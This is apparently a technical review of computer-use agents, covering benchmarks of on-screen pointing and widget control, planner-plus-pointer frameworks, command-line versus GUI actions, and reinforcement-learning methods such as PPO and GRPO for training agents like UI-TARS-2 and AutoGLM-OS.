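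Zooming mostly corrected near misses. Zhou and colleagues counted 306 clicks that landed just outside the target, up to five patches away. Cropping alone reduced these errors to 249, and cropping with twofold enlargement reduced them to 147. Cropping alone also made 107 correct answers wrong, compared with 33 when the model also enlarged the crop.

The evidence that pointing with attention works better than writing coordinates is less direct. In a controlled comparison on 45,000 samples, GUI-AIMA scored 43.4% and GUI-Actor, an earlier method that picks patches with an extra module, scored 36.0%, but neither method writes coordinates. GUI-AIMA also outscored GTA1-7B, a larger model, but its data could explain the lead.

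### Correcting a first guess

Cropping a screenshot may remove the context needed to tell two similar buttons apart. *Chain-of-Ground* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) kept the whole screenshot and marked the model's guess on it.

In the three-step version, UI-TARS-1.5-7B first proposes a position. The software draws a red circle with a radius of 100 pixels there and passes the marked screenshot and the instruction to Qwen3-VL-235B, which confirms or moves the position. The software then adds a blue square at this second position, and Qwen3-VL-32B gives the final one. None of the models needs further training.

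The best single model, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 63.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro. The score rose to 66.7% with two steps and 68.4% with three, a gain of 4.5 points using three model runs instead of one. On the team's own set of 420 photographed industrial control panels, two steps raised the best score from 83.1% to 90.0%.

Li, Yu and colleagues credit much of the gain to combining models with different weaknesses, but their results only weakly support this. Qwen3-VL-32B alone, run three times, scored 67.5%, within a point of the mixed system. The team also tried six three-step combinations on the benchmark, so the best score is probably slightly inflated.

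The marker seems to help. Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 61.4% to 64.3% when it received its first guess as text, and to 65.8% when the guess was marked on the image. The model was not tested on a second look without any guess, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from trying again.

### Scores in September 2026

Large general models then overtook all these methods. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, Claude Fable 5 scored 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Claude figure comes from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. GPT-6 Astra missed about 115 of the 1,581 targets. The announcement does not explain how the model processes images, so it is unclear whether the gain comes from resolution, training data or reasoning.

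### Text cursors, cell borders and icons

The gap between two letters is a smaller target than a button. *PointerBench* (Sacco, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this finer pointing with 1,500 generated screenshots of 1,024 × 768 pixels. A third show spreadsheets, a third text documents, and a third the interfaces of 100 professional applications. Some text tasks require a box around a passage. The box must cover at least 90% of the passage, and at least 70% of the box must lie on the passage. The table shows success rates in per cent.

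| Model | Spreadsheets | Text | Professional | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.8 | 63.2 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8 | 53.4 | 82.0 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with MVP | 68.4 | 34.0 | 75.4 | 59.3 |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2 | 25.8 | 73.6 | 54.5 |

MVP, or Multi-View Prediction, is another way of looking repeatedly: it combines a model's answers from several altered views of the same screen.

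The median text target covers about 225 pixels, the area of a square 15 pixels wide. Fable 5 found 90.2% of words but only 70.4% of single characters and 64.7% of caret positions, the places where typed text would appear. No leading model scored above 50% on carets immediately before, after or between words. Fable 5 scored 69.6% on both the English and the non-English items, so language was not the cause of the errors.

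Thin spreadsheet parts also caused errors. Fable 5 located every cell and header but hit only 78.1% of the handles for resizing rows. In the professional applications, icons made up 38% of the targets but 57% of the leading models' failures.

Pointing accuracy depends partly on whether the model reasons before answering. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 67.5% with reasoning off and 77.3% with reasoning set to low. The same change lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's average by 1.8 points.

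Some failures came from the coordinate format rather than from vision. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 3.1% because it mostly gave positions on a scale of 0 to 1,000 when the prompt had asked for pixels. It scored 78.1% after Sacco and colleagues converted its answers. A harness that expected pixels would have sent almost all the model's clicks to the wrong place.

### Sliders, splitters and menus

Many controls need more than one accurate click. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,910 short web tasks built around 97 types of widget, such as date pickers, sliders and tables with filters. In one task, the agent sees three similar tables and must filter only the invoices table for late payments in euros, then press that table's "Apply" button. A program checks the final state, so an agent that chooses the right filters but doesn't apply them fails. A person completed every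 task, taking 4.8 seconds and 2.7 steps on average, while agents had up to 20 steps per task.

The team ran the same models in the same harness with different views of the page. A model that saw only a screenshot had to give coordinates, but one that also had an accessibility tree could name an element instead. The difference between the two scores, shown here as percentages of tasks completed, is therefore a rough measure of how much having to point lowered each model's performance.

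| Model | Screenshot and tree | Screenshot only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0 | 50.5 |

GPT-5 mini scored 34 points lower when it had to point to a place on the screen, while GPT-5.4 did slightly better without the tree. With screenshots alone, GPT-5.4 scored 4.5 points higher than with the tree on uncluttered pages, but 9.7 points lower on moderately cluttered ones.

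The hardest widgets for agents were easy for people, who needed no more than two steps for each. The agents' average success rate was 24.4% for dragging a column to a new width, 38.3% for moving the divider between two panes and 39.9% for setting a slider with two handles.

Guan and colleagues sorted 8,864 failed runs by cause. In 20.2%, the agent found the right slider or meter but could not set the right value, overshooting and undershooting until its steps ran out. In 19.9%, it lost a temporary state such as an open menu or a text selection. It found the wrong element, or the wrong copy of an element, in 11.2%, and did not apply or confirm its changes in 11.6%. These shares depend on how the failures are sorted. When a language model classified the 2,752 failures of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it attributed 31.6% to the wrong element.

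The tests may understate what the models can do in their developers' products, because the harness showed no mouse pointer and did not use the developers' special tools for computer use.

### Understanding what an action changed

An agent has to compare the screens before and after a click to tell whether the click worked, and CogAgent could not make this comparison. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested this ability with recordings of office work on Linux.

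In 463 items, a model puts three shuffled screenshots in order. In 105 of these, one screenshot is an intruder from a different recording, which the model has to notice without being warned. Random guessing would succeed 8.3% of the time. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, with 65.1% on the ordinary items and 65.7% on those with an intruder. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the intruder up to 97.1% of the time, but it got both the intruder and the order right much less often. The open models GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 often repeated the order in which the screenshots arrived, which accounted for 38% to 46% of their errors.

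The other 1,550 items show the screen before and after one action, and the model has to name the action and its details. Pillai and colleagues scored this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of actions of each type that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that type. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.96 for clicks and 0.93 for typing, but 0.75 for drags, 0.70 for scrolls and 0.66 for key commands. It named the exact key combination in 46.4% of cases.

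A working agent's task is easier in one respect, because the attempted action is already known. But the agent can still mistake an unrelated change for success. Some results are barely visible. Saving a file, for example, may change only one character in the window's title bar.

### Does pointing still limit agents?

*Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025) introduced Jedi, a set of 4 million training examples for pointing, and reported that better pointing directly improved agents' ability to carry out tasks.

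Ordinary clicks now limit the strongest models much less. Claude Fable 5 hit 87.3% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. If it were no more accurate in everyday use and could never recover from a miss, it would complete ten clicks in a row only 26% of the time (0.873¹⁰ ≈ 0.26). But it finished 86.0% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks, so everyday targets must be easier to hit, or the agent must recover from many of its misses, and probably both.

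OpenAI's own scores also show pointing improving more than performance on long tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 23.1% of targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, while GPT-6 Astra missed 7.3%, a reduction of two thirds. On an offline subset of OSWorld 2.0, the partial score rose from 65.7% to 72.6%, which reduced the share of missed credit by only a fifth. Better pointing may explain little of that improvement, since the two models differ in many other ways. Most of the remaining losses on such long tasks probably come from planning and memory.

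Pointing remains a serious limit for small models, as GPT-5 mini's 34-point loss shows, and for any model on crowded screens. The strongest models still have trouble with carets, unlabelled icons and, judging by early-2026 models, controls they must drag to an exact value. An agent can sometimes avoid these problems by using the keyboard, such as moving the caret with the arrow keys, but video editors and drawing programs offer fewer workarounds.

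## How much do code, page structure and the surrounding software add?

CogAgent worked from screenshots alone, and a single model chose and located every click. Developers have since added page structure, a second model for pointing, repeated attempts and a command line. Such additions raised o3's score on OSWorld-Verified from 23.0% to as much as 61.1%, but they do less for models already trained to operate a computer. In one test, a model did as well without seeing the screen as it did working from screenshots.

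### The accessibility tree

In 2024 GPT-4 did more than twice as well on OSWorld with the accessibility tree as with screenshots, but by August 2026 almost none of the leading systems used the tree. In the maintainers' table, which Yutori reproduces, the only one that does is AutoGLM-OS-9B, from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, the developers of CogAgent. Its August 2025 version read the tree and completed 47.3% of the tasks within 50 steps. A September version did not use the tree and completed 48.0%.

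The gap between the two versions is two or three tasks. Both could also run code, and the team may have changed other things in between, so comparing them shows only that the model no longer needed the tree. Similarly, in Guan and colleagues' widget test, losing the tree hurt GPT-5 mini badly but not GPT-5.4, presumably because a model that points accurately relies less on the exact positions the tree gives.

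### A planner and a pointer

A reasoning model may correctly choose to open the Table menu and still click in the wrong place. Planner-plus-pointer systems give the two jobs to different models. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) describes how this works. At each step, the planner receives the user's instruction, a record of the run so far and the current screenshot, and writes its next action in words, such as "click the Table menu". A small pointing model takes that sentence and the same screenshot and returns coordinates, which the harness clicks. If the planner chooses a key press instead, the harness carries it out without the pointing model.

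Jedi-7B, the pointing model from *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, works in the same arrangement. The table shows OSWorld-Verified scores with 100 steps.

| Planner | Pointing model | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | none | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-7B | 29.3 |
| o3 | Jedi-7B | 51.0 |
| o3 | GTA1-7B | 53.1 |
| o3 | GTA1-32B | 55.4 |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-7B | 61.0 |
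| GPT-5 | GTA1-32B | 63.4 |

o3 more than doubled its score when Jedi-7B did the pointing, so its main limitation was finding things on the screen. Once a separate model did the pointing, changing the planner mattered more than changing the pointing model. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 as the planner added 21.7 points, and replacing o3 with GPT-5 added about 8. The larger GTA1 model hits 63.6% of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 50.1% for the smaller one, but using it added only 2.3 or 2.4 points. The planner mattered less on Windows Agent Arena, where all four GTA1 combinations completed between 47.9% and 51.2% of the tasks.

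The 2.1-point lead of GTA1-7B over Jedi-7B, both with o3, is hard to interpret. Each score comes from one run, and the maintainers' table marks GTA1 as able to run code and Jedi as unable to. GTA1's planner also proposes several actions at every step, and a judge, which can be the planner itself, picks one. Savarese and colleagues chose this method because an agent cannot try an action and then undo it. On the original OSWorld, eight proposals per step instead of one raised the score from 43.4% to 45.2% with 100 steps, and by a similar amount with 50.

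Training the reasoning model itself to operate a computer gives much of the same benefit as pairing it with GTA1-7B. Savarese and colleagues list OpenAI's computer-use version of o3 at 42.9% on the original OSWorld with 200 steps, while ordinary o3 with GTA1-7B reached 45.2% with 100 steps.

### Ten attempts and a judge

Simular's Agent S3 gained about 7 points with GPT-5 by attempting each task ten times from the same starting point and keeping one result. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* how it chooses that result without using the benchmark's checker.

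For each action in an attempt, a VLM compares two screenshots and writes down what changed. The first is taken before the action and has a marker where the pointer will land. The second is taken three seconds after the action and comes with an enlarged crop around the pointer. These notes, together with the attempt's first and last screenshots, form a short account of it. The judge then reads all ten accounts together and answers a multiple-choice question about which attempt did best.

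The paper's highest score, 72.6%, came from combining five attempts by GPT-5 with five by Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% with one attempt, so the 6.6-point gain reflects both the second model and the extra attempts.

Most of the gain came from comparing the attempts with one another. GPT-5 mini's single attempts averaged 49.8%. A judge that scored each of the ten attempts separately and kept the highest reached only 50.4%, while a judge that compared all ten reached 60.2%. The comparing judge reached 56.0% when it worked from a sample of the screenshots instead of the written accounts.

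The judge still sometimes picks a failed attempt when a successful one is available. In 159 tasks, GPT-5's ten attempts included both successes and failures, and the judge picked a successful one 78.4% of the time. The team checked the other 35 cases by hand and judged only 12 to be real mistakes, because the benchmark's scripts had rejected some valid solutions. In eight of the 12, the written account was wrong. In one, the VLM had missed the minus sign in a photo setting of −17.

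Using more kinds of model can make it harder for the judge to choose a successful attempt. With four attempts shared among GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, at least one attempt succeeded on 80.5% of the tasks, the highest rate of any mixture tested. But the attempts the judge chose succeeded on only 68.4%, compared with 69.9% when it chose from four attempts by Opus 4.5 alone.

One GPT-5 attempt at a task cost $0.72 on average and took about 15 minutes. Ten attempts, with the written accounts and the judging, cost between $7.30 and $8.30 per task, depending on whether the listed $0.11 for the accounts covers one attempt or all ten. Running the attempts in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the cost. The extra attempts solved about 26 more of the 361 tasks, at roughly $90 to $105 for each additional success, compared with about $1.15 per success for a single attempt per task.

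The method also needs a task that can safely be done ten times, since ten attempts to send an invoice could send ten invoices. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues warn that separate virtual machines do not isolate attempts that share an email account, cloud storage or a shopping cart.

### Code as an extra action

Agent S3's main agent can also hand a task, such as filtering a spreadsheet, to a coding agent. The coding agent writes Python or shell commands for up to 20 steps, reading the terminal's output after each. It then returns a summary and a checklist, which the main agent uses to check the result on the screen.

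Simular measured what this added by changing its previous framework, Agent S2, in stages. All three versions used GPT-5.

| Version | Tasks completed (%) | Model calls per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2, with a manager model above the worker | 48.8 | 73.6 | 39 |
| Agent S2 without the manager | 57.9 | 41.4 | 19 |
| Agent S3, which adds the coding agent | 62.6 | 35.1 | 15 |

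Removing the manager, which divided each task into subgoals in advance, helped more than adding a component. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that the subgoals could go out of date while the worker was still following them. GPT-5 planned well enough without them, so surrounding software that helps one generation of models can hold back the next.

*CoAct-1* (2025) describes a framework with a similar division of labour. An Orchestrator splits up the task and gives each part to a Programmer, which writes code, or to a GUI Operator, which clicks. Using o3, o4-mini and OpenAI's computer-use model, it scored 59.9% with 100 steps. In the maintainers' table, the computer-use model scored 30.5% by itself and o3 scored 23.0%. The combination is clearly better than either of these models, but the scores do not separate the effect of the code from that of the Orchestrator.

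### The same model without a screen

In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of code by running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on OSWorld twice, with the same tasks, virtual machines and instructions but different tools. One agent saw screenshots and used the mouse and keyboard. The other never saw the screen and used shell commands, code and a programming interface for controlling the browser.

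OSWorld's scripts sometimes accept only one way of completing a task, so the team had another copy of GPT-5.5 score the runs instead. It read the task's checking rules, the agent's full record and the state of the machine, and judged whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted by any means. Its default verdict was failure, and people then reviewed its reasoning.

| Application | Commands only (%) | Vision only (%) | Steps, commands | Steps, vision |
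|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (images) | 57.7 | 42.3 | 17.9 | 24.7 |
| VS Code (programming) | 82.6 | 72.7 | 7.0 | 13.8 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 89.4 | 82.6 | 12.1 | 27.7 |
| VLC (video) | 76.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Chrome | 72.5 | 70.2 | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 91.5 | 89.4 | 9.8 | 30.3 |
| Operating system | 70.8 | 69.6 | 6.6 | 10.6 |
| Several applications | 79.2 | 83.7 | 16.4 | 42.3 |
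| Thunderbird (email) | 73.3 | 78.6 | 19.7 | 27.9 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 78.3 | 87.0 | 11.3 | 27.6 |
| Overall | 79.1 | 77.3 | 14.3 | 29.0 |

The agent that could not see the screen finished slightly more tasks in about half the steps, though the ratio is approximate because the two kinds of step are not quite equivalent. The saving in steps was largest in spreadsheets, where one command can change a whole column, and smallest in the video player. Commands had their largest lead in GIMP, an image editor where many edits, such as changing an image's brightness or size, are arithmetic on pixels that a short program can do.

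The 1.8-point gap in success is about six or seven tasks, too small to show that commands are more accurate. The gap may also be biased because, as Li, Zhou and colleagues explain, their judge can miss the vision agent's report that one of OSWorld's infeasible tasks cannot be done if the report appears only on the screen. A handful of such misses would be enough to close or reverse the gap. The safest conclusion is that the two approaches are tied in accuracy and that commands take clearly fewer steps.

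Commands can't replace the screen on every kind of task. The *WeaveBench* benchmark contains 114 tasks, chosen because each needs both. In one, the agent was filling in an insurance form when its typing tool dropped Chinese characters, so it entered them through the shell, then went back to the mouse to drag a puzzle piece into place. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 35.1% of the tasks with both kinds of tool, 3.5% with commands only and 1.8% with the screen only. The single-tool scores are low largely because the tasks were chosen to need both, and the screen-only runs also failed because their screenshots filled the model's input before the task was over.

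### Mixing clicks and commands

Several 2026 systems, including those in *CUA-Master* and *CUA-Universe*, let one model choose between clicks and commands at each step. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detail on how a trained model uses this choice. After a click, the model receives a new screenshot. After a command, it also receives the command's output, any error messages and a code that shows whether the command succeeded. It can put several actions into one turn, such as a series of keyboard shortcuts, when it does not need to see the result of each.

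The 27-billion-parameter version completed 79.5% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks in Alibaba's own test. Commands made up 40.7% of its actions, and it used at least one command in 92.0% of the tasks. It grouped 39.6% of its actions into batches averaging 3.1 actions. Three quarters of the batches contained only GUI actions, so batching mostly saved turns between clicks and key presses.

In one task, the agent had to find a particular city photo and some usable filters among many image files. It wrote a script that combined all the candidates into one picture, looked at it once, then returned to the graphical programs to assemble a presentation. With clicks alone, it would have had to open the images one by one.

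The report includes no run of the same model with clicks alone, so it is unclear how much of the 79.5% depends on commands. Holo3-35B-A3B, a model of similar total size, scored 80.4% in the maintainers' test without a separate channel for code. Commands may therefore matter more for speed than for success on tasks of this length.

### Is it a fault to avoid the interface?

Steelman Labs argues in *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) that current agents "mostly avoid the interface". Its main examples come from the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, in which agents contacted a website's server directly instead of filling in its forms. The company sees this as a way around agents' weakness at using the interface. On WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require quick reactions and mouse control, people succeed more than 95% of the time and models score far lower. The company also argues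 that some work can only be done through the interface, that bypassing it can have side effects, and that a click should take less work than the workaround. Steelman Labs has a stake in this conclusion because it is developing a rival design with a separate model for motor control.

The opposing view is that a user who wants a column sorted does not care how the agent does it. *CoAct-1* calls many GUI actions "redundant and brittle" and proposes replacing them with code. Li, Zhou and colleagues applied the same view in their scoring, accepting any method that delivered what the user wanted. Steelman Labs concedes that some people will see an advantage in calling a server directly.

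The OSWorld comparison goes against Steelman Labs on efficiency, since the agent with commands needed half as many steps. But the company has a point about side effects. In one Agent S3 run, the agents had to hide the spreadsheet rows that contained "N/A". The main agent assumed, without checking, that the coding agent had failed, and started again with the mouse. In a *WeaveBench* run, GPT-5.4 correctly edited a document's file from the command line, but LibreOffice still displayed the old copy. The model concluded that its edit had not worked and overwrote the corrected file with a stale version.

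How much a shortcut adds also depends on whether it would exist outside the test. Agent S3's instructions to its coding agent include the test machine's administrator password, which few employers would give to an agent. On a locked office computer, or on a website that refuses automated requests, the agent would have to use the screen.

How much an agent appears to avoid the GUI depends on how its actions are classified. An agent can send a mouse click through the shell, and *HybridCUA* (2026) classes that as a GUI action. When Li, Zhou and colleagues recounted GPT-5.5's *WeaveBench* runs this way, the share of GUI operations rose from 33.9% to 62.9%.

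If an agent can run commands, its score is weak evidence of skill with a screen, because GPT-5.5 reached 79.1% without a screen. The score is better evidence of how much work the agent would finish on a machine where it has a shell. The "no coding action" label in the maintainers' table does not fully separate agents that can run commands from those that can't, since an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can still open a terminal window and type.

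### Do frameworks keep their lead?

The table compares the best agentic framework on OSWorld-Verified with the best single model that used only the GUI, using the dates in Yutori's copy.

| By the end of | Best framework | Score (%) | Best single model | Score (%) | Framework's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | CoAct-1 | 60.8 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9 | 16.9 |
| October 2025 | Agent S3, ten attempts | 69.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9 | 7.0 |
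| January 2026 | Agent S3, ten attempts, two models | 72.6 | Kimi K2.5 | 63.3 | 9.3 |
| March 2026 | HIPPO Agent | 74.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | 2.4 |
| April 2026 | OpenAPA | 78.3 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4 | −2.1 |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent | 83.6 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 80.4 | 3.2 |
| 7 August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0 | 4.2 |

Frameworks usually stay ahead, but by less than in 2025, and a new model can erase a particular framework's lead within months. Agent S3 reached 72.6% in December 2025 with ten attempts per task. By March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had scored 72.1% with one attempt and no framework. Frameworks were already ahead in April 2025, when *Agent S2* (2025) reported that its framework with Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Anthropic's own agent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 29.6% in relative terms on OSWorld with 50 steps.

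Intelligence Indeed's agent, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, made one attempt per task, with a limit of 100 steps. Its entry does not name the underlying model, so its 4.2-point lead over Fable 5, or about 15 tasks, could come from the framework, a strong model or both. Each score comes from a single run.

Comparisons that hold the model fixed are more informative. Ordinary o3 gained 38.1 points in Agent S3, rising from 23.0% alone to 61.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic trained to use computers, gained 9.4 points in Pointer Agent, rising from 72.1% alone to 81.5%. That gain is only 3.0 points over the 78.5% that Anthropic measured with its own revised harness. A framework adds less when the model can already point, plan and check its work.

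The choice of framework still matters. With 100 steps and one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0% in Agent S3, 67.1% in UiPath's Screen Agent, 74.5% in HIPPO Agent and 76.3% in VLAA-GUI. Code actions alone do not explain the ranking, because Agent S3 had them and UiPath's system, which scored slightly higher, did not.

Models can also depend heavily on a familiar harness. On the 114 *WeaveBench* tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 41.2% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. GPT-5.5 passed 35.1% in Codex CLI and 14.9% in Claude Code. Li, Zhou and colleagues attribute these drops to differences in how the harnesses describe their tools and organise the model's turns.

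## Do models trained for computer use beat general ones?

Several developers train models mainly to operate a computer, and frameworks add less to a model that can already do so. This training reliably improves a given model, in one case by 40 points on OSWorld-Verified. But among models that work only through the graphical interface, the best specialised model in the maintainers' table has usually scored below the best general one. Specialised models have led only briefly, in October 2025 and from April to July 2026.

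### A blurred border

On the OSWorld site, Xie and colleagues define a general model as one with broad abilities that users can prompt to operate a computer, just as they can prompt it to converse or program. They define a specialised model as one trained specifically to operate computers. Its other abilities are out of scope, and its developers do not emphasise them in their reports.

Whether a model is labelled general or specialised depends partly on how its developers describe it. Yutori's copy of the table lists EvoCUA as general, although Meituan made it by training Qwen3-VL further on computer tasks. It lists ByteDance's UI-TARS model of July 2025 as general and UI-TARS-2, from September, as specialised, although UI-TARS-2 can also program. According to ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), the model solved 68.7% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real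 software.

General models now get computer-use training too, so they differ from specialized models mainly in how much of their training goes to computer use. *CUA-Gym*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues, presents 32,122 practice tasks for GUI agents, each with a program that checks the result. Members of Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes general models, helped build the set.

### Learning from recordings: OpenCUA

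Wang and colleagues trained OpenCUA by supervised fine-tuning alone, so the model learned to reproduce recorded examples. While annotators worked on their own computers, a recorder they had installed saved the screen, the mouse and keyboard input, and the accessibility tree. The published set has 22,625 tasks, averaging 18.6 steps each.

A recording contains thousands of small events, so the team merged mouse movements into clicks and drags, and key presses into text, then paired each action with a screenshot. For clicks, they used a frame from before the pointer started moving, because a frame from the moment of the click would show the pointer already on the button and give away the answer.

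OpenCUA also kept recordings that contained mistakes. While writing the reasoning for each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the screens before and after the action and flagged wrong or redundant actions. The model did not learn to imitate the flagged actions, but it did learn from Claude's comments on them in later steps. In a test on part of the data, this raised OSWorld success from 11.5% to 15.3%.

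The 72B model first trained on 250 billion tokens of pointing examples, tutorials, descriptions of how screens change, and general data. It then trained on another 16 billion tokens focused on carrying out whole tasks.

### Learning by trial and error: UI-TARS-2

Recordings mostly show screens that a competent person reaches, so an agent that has just clicked the wrong button may face a screen unlike any in its training data. Reinforcement learning, which GTA1's developers used for pointing, can also train an agent on whole tasks. The agent attempts a task in working software, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely.

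ByteDance used a standard method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each piece of output, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,A\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the output's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that made the attempt. The advantage $A$ measures how much better the result was than a separate value model predicted. Clipping keeps one batch of attempts from changing the agent too much. If $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$ is 0.2, raising a good output's probability by more than 20% doesn't increase the objective any further.

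ByteDance began the series with *UI-TARS* (2025), which replaced separate modules with a single model. For UI-TARS-2 it started from its general model Seed1.6, with 230 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and repeated three stages:

1. **Continued pre-training.** The model learned from tutorials, videos and recordings in which people spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked. In a pilot study, ByteDance had found it nearly impossible to reconstruct people's reasons afterwards.
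2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model proposed each action in a live virtual machine, and an annotator accepted or replaced it. The data therefore included screens that the model's own choices led to.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practised on web research questions, tasks on 690 websites, and small browser games.

After each round, ByteDance added the model's best new attempts to the fine-tuning data and the rest to the pre-training data. It trained separate versions for different kinds of task, then merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The merged model did almost as well on each kind of task as the best separate version.

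The table shows ByteDance's own results, in per cent, with the original OSWorld tasks.

| Model | OSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | AndroidWorld | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 24.6 | – | 44.6 | – |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 42.5 | 42.1 | 64.2 | 75.8 |
| UI-TARS-2 before the last reinforcement learning | 43.0 | – | 64.6 | 83.7 |
| UI-TARS-2 | 47.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 88.2 |

On desktops and phones, UI-TARS-2 matched its predecessor until the last round of reinforcement learning, which added 4.5 points on desktops and 8.7 on phones. On the web, the earlier stages contributed more. Reinforcement learning probably helped there too, since the fine-tuning data included attempts by models from earlier rounds.

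### AutoGLM-OS, from CogAgent's laboratory

*ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu et al., 2025) describes how AutoGLM-OS-9B was trained. Its best version builds on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, a vision-language model whose paper has the same first author as CogAgent's. The earlier version, which read the accessibility tree, builds on the language model GLM-4-9B-0414.

The VLM version's 48.0% score is not comparable with that of an agent that only clicks, because AutoGLM-OS can also call ready-made functions that control applications through code. Giving GPT-4o the same functions, without additional training, raised its OSWorld score from 11.2% to 26.2%.

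For the imitation stage, the team had several commercial models attempt about 8,000 tasks. On tasks that none of them solved, a strong model chosen at random picked each action, because models with similar overall scores have different strengths. The team kept only the successful attempts, which totaled more than 180,000 steps.

The reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value model. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each step's advantage comes from comparing the attempts:

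$$A = \frac{r - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

A step has reward $r = 1$ if it is correctly formatted and belongs to a successful attempt, and 0 otherwise. $R$ is the set of rewards for all steps in the group. If one of four equally long attempts succeeds and all its steps are correctly formatted, each of those steps gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every other step gets about −0.58.

If every attempt fails, the agent learns nothing from comparing them, so it needs some skill from imitation before trial and error can help. Tencent, which also trains its agent UI-Mate with GRPO, leaves out groups in which every attempt fails (*UI-Mate*, 2026).

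Lai and colleagues measured the effect of each stage on OSWorld with another base model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| Stage | All tasks (%) | Tasks across several applications (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2 | 3.3 |
| Imitation | 31.9 | 10.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 42.0 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 41.5 | 18.9 |
| Second round of reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 27.2 |

Imitation produced the largest gain overall. Reinforcement learning then stalled as the model's choices became less varied, so the team fine-tuned the model on successes from many points in the training run. This fine-tuning hardly changed the score but made the model's behaviour more varied, and a second round of reinforcement learning brought further gains.

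Developers disagree about the best reinforcement learning algorithm. ByteDance found that PPO clearly beat GRPO in early trials, but Zhipu AI, Tencent and H Company all chose GRPO.

### Deciding whether an attempt succeeded

A script can read the score in a game, but most software has no such score. For open-ended website tasks, ByteDance had UI-TARS-2 judge the attempts from the text history and the last five screenshots. On 300 runs that people had labelled, it had an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100, but it still accepted a fairly high share of failed runs. ByteDance argues that this did little harm because failed runs also contain many correct steps.

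Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried to correct for such errors. Their judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, sees only the instruction and the final screenshot. They first measured how often it rejects a success ($e_+$) and accepts a failure ($e_-$), then replaced each verdict $\tilde r$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

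Suppose the judge rejects 10% of successes and accepts 20% of failures. Scoring each acceptance as 1.14 and each rejection as −0.29 makes real successes average 1 and real failures average 0. The formula gives every acceptance the same score, so it cannot identify which ones are false.

After training on the corrected verdicts, a UI-TARS agent's score rose from 28.3% to 43.2% on OSWorld, from 33.1% to 44.2% on Windows Agent Arena, and from 8.4% to 20.3% on macOSWorld, which tests agents on Mac computers. Training on the uncorrected verdicts gave gains about 5 points smaller on average.

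The programs that check agents' work can also be wrong. Tencent's automated audit of programs that had already passed a consistency test found that about 18% did not match their instructions, most often because they were too strict.

### The same model before and after training

The best evidence for specialisation comes from comparing a specialised model with the general model it was built from. Wang and colleagues confirm that OpenCUA-72B was built from Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The scores below are task success rates in per cent.

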